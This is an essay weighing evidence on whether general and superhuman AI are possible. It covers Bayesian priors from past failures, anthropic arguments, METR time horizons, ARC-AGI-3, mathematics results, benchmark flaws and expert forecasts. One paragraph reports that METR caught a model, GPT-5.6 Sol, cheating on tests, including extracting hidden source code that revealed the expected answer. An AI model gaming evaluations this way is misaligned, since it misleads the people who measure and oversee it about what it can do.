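| 1 in 100 | 59 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 1 in 300 | 81 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93 per cent | 52 per cent |

How much seventy years of failure can show depends on how hard the task seemed at the start. The failure is almost conclusive evidence for someone who expected quick success, but almost worthless to someone who expected the work to take centuries, because that person has seen little they didn't expect.

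In this model, the chance of success within the first m − 1 years is exactly 50 per cent. Failures would have to continue for eight times that long to raise belief in impossibility from 50 to 90 per cent. With m = 300, that is about 2,400 years, longer than alchemists spent trying to make gold.

People may also be unsure how hard the task is. Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent belief that AGI is impossible, 25 per cent that it is easy (m = 2) and 25 per cent that it is hard (m = 300). After seventy failures, those beliefs become 71, 0.5 and 29 per cent. The failures almost eliminate the easy case, which counts against early optimists such as Herbert Simon, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the task is hard or impossible.

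Superhuman general AI is at least as hard to build as AGI, so its first-year chance of success should be no higher. This makes the same failures even weaker evidence that it is impossible. The starting figure of 50 per cent is only an illustration. Davidson used 10 or 20 per cent, partly because the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist. That reason is weaker for superhuman general intelligence, since no living thing has it.

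One of Davidson's reasons for choosing a low first-year chance is partly circular. If that chance were 1 in 10, someone who was 20 per cent sure in 1956 that AGI was impossible should have been 67 per cent sure by 2020. Davidson rejected 1 in 10 partly because he found 67 per cent implausibly high, but a sceptic who doubts that AGI is possible could accept that figure.

### Counting computing power instead of years

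Counting calendar years gives a failure in 1957 as much weight as one in 2025. The IBM 704, a leading scientific computer of the 1950s, could do about 12,000 additions a second. Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, about eighty billion times as many. If AGI needs anything like that much computing, the failures of the 1950s provide almost no evidence about whether it is possible.

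Davidson therefore also counted attempts by computing power, treating every 1 per cent increase in the computing used for the largest AI system as a new attempt. The result depends heavily on when the count begins. He again started from a 20 per cent belief in impossibility. In one calculation, which began in 1956 and assumed that extra computing helps a great deal, that belief rose to 50 per cent by 2020. It rose only to 22 per cent when he started the count at the point where AI systems used about 10²¹ operations, enough to run a brain-sized program for two weeks.

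That second calculation gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time a system uses 10⁴¹ operations, Ajeya Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution. The expected effort is then twenty tenfold increases. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest system in 2020, used about 3 × 10²³ operations, or about two and a half tenfold increases. If AGI is possible, the chance of having failed by that point is 20 / 22.5, or 89 per cent, so a 50 per cent belief that AGI is impossible would rise only to 53 per cent. The largest training runs have since grown more than a thousandfold, and counting those runs as failures too would raise the belief to about 56 per cent.

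By this measure, most of the relevant attempts are very recent. Evidence against AGI can also build up faster than when counting years, because each tenfold increase in computing uses up a twentieth of the expected effort, however little time it takes. Someone who thought AGI needed only about as much computing as a child's brain performs while growing up would have much more reason to be disappointed, because the largest systems have already passed Davidson's estimate of that amount, 10²⁴ operations.

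### Deutsch's verdict

David Deutsch wrote in 2012 that AGI research had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. In the version published by the Oxford Martin School, he added that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been. In 1950, Turing had expected that by 2000 people would speak of thinking machines without being contradicted. Deutsch blamed the failure on philosophical mistakes but still thought AGI was possible.

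That same autumn a neural network won the ImageNet contest for recognising photographs, with far fewer errors than its rivals. In 2016 a program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind the language models that can now discuss almost any subject. If AGI means matching people across most cognitive tasks, the claim of "no progress" now looks wrong. But Deutsch requires an AGI to create new explanations, and he doesn't regard doing more tasks as a step towards that.

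Both sides of this disagreement can draw support from the history of the nuclear reactor. No reactor worked until 2 December 1942, but Fermi could tell he was making progress before then because he was measuring k and knew it had to exceed 1. His test pile of uranium and graphite in September 1941 implied a k of 0.87 for a pile of unlimited size, and by the summer of 1942 purer materials had raised the figure to just above 1. AI researchers have no such number, so they can't settle whether higher test scores are progress towards general intelligence.

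Improving Rutherford's proton beams would never have led to the reactor, which depended on Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction and the discovery of fission. Deutsch thinks AGI may likewise require "just a single idea", though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. If he is right, decades of failure are little evidence of what would happen once somebody had that idea, but they also give no reason to expect anyone to have it soon.

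### Pereira's argument from being human

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, bases a sceptical argument on the fact that we are human, rather than on failed attempts. It uses anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that somebody is around to observe something. Suppose one variant of a gene is carried by 95 per cent of people and another by 5 per cent. Someone who learns which variant they have, but not which is common, should bet that theirs is the common one. Pereira applies the same idea to kinds of mind:

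1. If people create one superintelligence, many will follow.
2. If there are many, they will account for most of the conscious experience there ever is.
3. A person should reason as if their present experience were a random sample of all conscious experience, with larger minds counting for more.
4. Human experience would be a very unlikely sample if superintelligences accounted for most of it.
5. Therefore people will probably not create a superintelligence.

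An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose human minds account for half of all experience if nobody builds a superintelligence, and a thousandth if somebody does. Someone who starts with even odds and then takes account of being human should put the chance of superintelligence at about 0.2 per cent.

Pereira gives larger minds more weight because animals greatly outnumber people, and without the weighting, being human would already be unlikely. He admits that nobody knows whether human minds are large enough, in this sense, to make up for their small numbers. The second premise requires superintelligences to be conscious, but Bostrom's definition leaves that open. If they are not, Pereira's argument does not apply to them.

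Pereira defends sampling from the future with an example from the philosopher John Leslie. Experimenters give emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people in a later century. Someone with an emerald who has to guess which group they belong to should guess the later, larger one. But the later group in that example is certain to exist, whereas the argument is about whether future superintelligences will exist.

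Some philosophers cancel the effect by adding a principle that a person should favour hypotheses with more observers, since those make the person's own existence more likely. In the invented example, the future with superintelligences contains 500 times as much experience as the one without. Weighting the two futures accordingly restores the even odds. This principle has strange consequences too. For example, someone who accepts it should be nearly certain, before anyone has looked, that the universe is crowded.

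The choice of comparison group can reverse the conclusion. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposed sampling only from people interested in when AI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, a typical member lives shortly before that point, so AI is probably close.

Pereira says that his argument does not prove that nobody will create a superintelligence, or show what would prevent it. Building one might be too difficult, or people might destroy themselves first. The argument also covers all intelligent species, so it implies only that too few of them build superintelligences for those machines to account for most experience. Even if that is right, a superintelligence could be physically possible, and humans could be one of the few species to build one.

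## AI systems since 2019 and what present progress shows

In 2019 the best language models could write a plausible paragraph, but they could complete only software tasks that take a person a few seconds. By the spring of 2026 the best model could complete about half of the test tasks that take a skilled programmer two working days. People who argue from progress that superhuman AI is possible rely on records like this one. The strength of this evidence depends on the tests, which mostly use tasks that a computer can mark.

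### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Its researchers introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed.
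2. It runs an AI model on each task six times.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time.

The curve has this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. With β = 1, a model whose horizon is two hours would succeed on two thirds of one-hour tasks and one third of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

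| Model | Year of release | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In the 2025 paper, METR's researchers found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

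These numbers are less exact than they look. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 137 minutes to 214. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the larger set take a person eight hours or more. When a model passes nearly every task, its horizon lies near or beyond the longest ones, so the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent depends on a handful of results. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. She adds that METR's staff often had to guess the human times for the longest tasks. In May METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

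Cheating by models made the measurements less reliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR reported that the test result depended heavily on how it detected and scored such attempts.

A steady doubling time for AI time horizons is not the same as steady progress through harder problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

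METR released new tasks in November 2026, including much longer and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement.

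### Unfamiliar games and research mathematics

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. In one game, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who could solve all of them. It then set each level's baseline at the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A model scores well only if it finishes levels without wasting many moves.

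When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent in September, depending on the harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

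| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 per cent | 96.7 per cent |
| Low | 17.5 per cent | 98.0 per cent |
| High | 54.8 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| Maximum | 62.7 per cent | 98.6 per cent |

The Standard figure is the one to compare with other models. The higher figure is still legitimate, because a person playing the games also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more moves than people even when they won, but with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

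FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, each with an answer that a computer can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems. Epoch later corrected errors affecting 42 per cent of the problems across FrontierMath, and in June 2026 it published a revised Tier 4 with 43 problems. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on that version in September.

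The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the problems changed, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, an overall score of 5 per cent would have meant only about 9 per cent on the rest. A bigger concern is that OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, although Epoch kept some back.

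### What people infer from the record

People draw three conclusions from figures like these, often without separating them. Each needs a premise that the figures don't supply.

| Conclusion | Extra premise |
|---|---|
| AI has met no barrier in the range tested so far | The tests measure the abilities they are supposed to measure |
| The growth will continue | Whatever drives the growth will last, and no ceiling lies just ahead |
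| The growth leads to superhuman general AI | Gains on tested tasks carry over to nearly all others, and go well past the best people |

The modest claim about barriers is the best supported. It also weakens the sceptics' case somewhat, since anyone who thought that no machine could learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person now has to propose a different limit, but it leaves open whether AI will meet other limits later.

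### Whether the scores can be trusted

Landgrebe and Smith, who think AGI is mathematically impossible, give three main reasons for thinking the test scores are poor evidence even of what AI can do now.

The first is contamination, which happens when a model's training data include the test questions or their answers. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, which contains many tests and discussions of them. In one experiment that Landgrebe and Smith cite, researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to fill it in. Some commercial models could do so, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects contamination in all its forms.

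They also complain that some tests are faulty. The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems on which the top models scored about 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on it. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some of the tests rejected correct solutions. The staff also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

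Tests that reject correct work make a model look worse than it is, while memorised solutions make it look better. If all 82 flawed problems were unsolvable as written, a programmer who had not seen the solutions could score at most about 84 per cent, so a much higher score would suggest memorisation. Landgrebe and Smith also point to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that uses private code, on which leading models at first scored about 23 per cent. They accept that part of the drop came from harder problems.

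Finally, they say that companies optimise for the score, and they cite Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Chatbot Arena, for example, ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If a company tests twenty equally good versions, and chance gives each rating a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 19 points too high.

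All this weakens the case that AI has met no barrier so far, but it does not show that a barrier exists. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that it would be a mistake to treat bad benchmarks as proof of their thesis, because the thesis is about every possible machine and the faults are in particular tests. They also acknowledge that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests that resist contamination.

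ARC-AGI-3 is at least partly such a test, because Astra's score comes from games that ARC Prize does not publish, though developers can still train models on similar games. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training, and the rise in scores from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent counts against a strong version of that prediction. They could answer that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike the open, changing environments their non-ergodicity argument is about.

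### Mathematics that nobody had solved

AI solutions to previously unsolved mathematical problems are the best evidence against the view that AI only repeats what it has seen, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody knew. FrontierMath problems are weaker evidence because the people who wrote them know the answers.

An early example involves cap sets, which are collections of points in a grid, with three positions along each dimension, in which no three points lie on a line. Mathematicians wanted to know how large a cap set can be. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind had a language model write and revise programs that build cap sets, and kept the programs that did best. One found a cap set of 512 points. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can easily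 verify the result by checking 130,816 pairs.

Most results are proofs, which take more work to check. In October 2025 OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found solutions other people had already published. He had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers. But in January 2026 two AI systems produced a new proof for Erdős problem 728, about the divisibility of factorials, and wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The mathematician Terence Tao reviewed the case and judged that AI had solved the problem more or less on its own. Few people had seriously tried it before.

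OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model has helped to solve long-standing open problems. In October 2026 the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI said that the results without them could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches its English description, because the computer checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement.

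The cap set and problem 728 results have therefore passed independent checks, whereas most of the 722 manuscripts are too recent to treat as settled. The checked results show that AI systems can find some mathematics that no person had found, but not how much a model could do in a field where no computer can check the answer.

### Why early growth does not reveal a ceiling

People who expect the growth to continue usually point out how smooth it has been. But growth that will eventually stop can look exactly the same at first. A quantity that starts at x₀, doubles every d years to begin with and levels off at a ceiling K follows a logistic curve:

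x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

Suppose a time horizon starts at one minute and at first doubles every six months. The table shows its length under two ceilings and with no ceiling.

| Years elapsed | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63 minutes | 64 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 4.5 | 7.9 hours | 8.5 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 6 | 41 hours | 68 hours | 68 hours |
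| 7.5 | 85 hours | 518 hours | 546 hours |

After four and a half years, the lower ceiling shortens the horizon by only 8 per cent. No existing test could detect a difference that small, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Three years later, the lower ceiling shortens the horizon by more than 80 per cent.

METR chose not to fit a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown and because tiny differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to estimate a ceiling from the data, but they aren't evidence that no ceiling exists, and the table provides no evidence that one does.

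Knowing what drives the growth would help more than having more years of data. Much of it comes from spending, which can't keep multiplying for ever. If the cost of the largest training run started at 1 billion dollars and tripled every year, it would reach 59 trillion dollars in ten years, about half of what the whole world produces in a year. After that, progress would have to come from better methods or cheaper chips, and scaling laws don't predict how much progress those could bring.

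AI itself might supply the better methods. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times), and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted part of the evidence, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the speed-up will fade when spending falls.

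### From tested tasks to everything else

A machine can be far better than people at one thing without becoming any better at others. The chess program Stockfish has a rating of about 3,600 on lists of computer players, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882. In chess a player rated D points below an opponent should score this fraction of the available points:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player rated 718 points below an opponent is expected to score about 1.6 points in a hundred games. The comparison between people and programs is rough because they play in separate pools. Chess programs have improved for nearly three decades since Deep Blue, but they still can't do anything except play chess.

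Language models are much broader than Stockfish, so they provide better evidence. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended time-horizon measurements to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends in these domains, but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

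Claude Mythos Preview is still unreliable on long tasks. Its 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is at least 16 hours, but according to Naam its 80 per cent horizon is only about 4 hours. Applying METR's formula to those two figures gives a 99 per cent horizon of about ten minutes. This is only an extrapolation, because METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon. METR says that measuring one would take many more short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the horizon at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others. If it does, and the doubling time stays at four months, models would be 99 per cent reliable on 16-hour tasks a little over two years after Mythos Preview.

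Real work is also messier than test tasks. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and the people it pays know as little about the background as a new employee would. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents completed tasks for its own researchers without help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
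| Four to eight hours of human work | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

The agents are improving fast, but they still perform far below the level METR's horizons suggest. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

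Naam calculates from such reports that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous requests and broken tools. If he is right, their success rate falls only from 80 per cent on tasks of a quarter of an hour to 46 per cent on tasks of several hours. Length is then only part of the problem, since they often fail at short tasks too. Naam concludes that popular charts greatly overstate what AI can do. He also notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, so the rate of improvement on real work is what matters. He thinks this rate has been much slower than forecast.

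Open-ended research is harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are a very small sample, and authors may be hard to please on a question they have already answered. But METR found something similar in November, when it asked models to design new tests for AI and its staff considered none of them useful.

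Other recent evaluations also show that a gap remains. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scores 12 per cent on a new test covering fields such as chip design, law and finance. Low scores on new tests, such as the near-zero initial scores on ARC-AGI-3, are weaker evidence than they seem, because test makers look for tasks that current models fail.

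None of these gaps is known to be permanent, but they show that it is an assumption that success on tested tasks will extend to nearly all tasks. They also show that AI does best on the tests people quote most. Unlike most other work, mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for answers that pass an automatic check.

### LeCun's case against language models

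LeCun expects machines to match people and doesn't think human intelligence is the limit, but he thinks language models are the wrong way to get there. In a conversation with Manyika, published early in 2026 before Astra, he bases this view on how the models work, so his reasons would hold even if their scores kept rising.

LeCun says that predicting future video frames in full doesn't work well. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because there is a finite number of them, but a video camera records far more detail than anyone could predict, such as how every leaf on a tree will move. He says science succeeds by leaving out such details, as the gas laws leave out the motion of individual molecules. He wants AI systems that learn which details to ignore and then predict what remains. His design for this is called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture).

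LeCun also thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, meaning a way to predict the results of its actions. With one, it can search for a series of actions that leads to its goal, even in a new situation. A pure language model produces its answer one piece at a time, without this kind of search. Developers can make it generate many answers and pick the best, which LeCun calls a very primitive form of search.

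Finally, he argues that although developers correct a model's mistakes by training it on good answers, they can never cover every question. Sooner or later a user asks something unusual, and a system that seemed brilliant gives a stupid answer.

Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 counts against part of LeCun's argument. In unfamiliar games, Astra wrote itself compact notes on where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in which order. That looks a lot like building a world model and planning with it. LeCun could fairly reply that the games are tiny and follow exact rules, unlike a kitchen or a busy street, and that a system which reasons at length before acting is no longer a pure language model. Tests that run on a screen also leave his objection about the physical world largely unanswered.

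If LeCun is right, the present trend will level off short of general intelligence, and going further will require a new idea. That would be bad for companies that rely on scaling up their models, but it wouldn't make superhuman AI impossible.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch on 3 September 2026 that people might look back on this as the time when someone created AGI. He also said, "I think it might be about this model". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the objections that followed.

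Many criticisms were about the headline score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that ARC Prize had published a figure of 62.7 per cent on the same day. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, noticed that OpenAI had changed several other published figures after the launch. They attributed this to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the highest score.

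Independent measurements were mixed. The firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as GPT-5.6 Sol and found that Astra had become worse at some kinds of work, including customer support. Astra came first on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, with 166 points to Sol's 162. But Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that this lead came from mathematics and that Claude Fable 5.1 was still ahead in software.

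ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, and its games test only a small part of that. If AGI instead means matching people across most or all cognitive tasks, the evidence also suggests that Astra falls short, since even its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee. Brockman was less definite than some of the headlines, and someone with a looser definition of AGI could agree with him without disputing any of these results.

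### What experts forecast

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AGI, which it defined as AI that does better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

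Anyone who thinks AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century must also think it at least 80 per cent likely to be possible. The experts' remaining 20 per cent includes the chance that AGI is impossible, but also futures in which it arrives after 2100, governments ban it, a war prevents it or the panel can't agree on whether a system qualifies.

The survey shows what informed people believe, but they rely on test results and arguments that anyone can examine, and they have no theory of intelligence either. The institute says recent results suggest that the median expert has substantially underestimated the pace of progress. The question was also about AI that beats most professionals. An AI could do that in every office job and still fall short of the best people in each field, whom a superintelligence would have to exceed by a wide margin.
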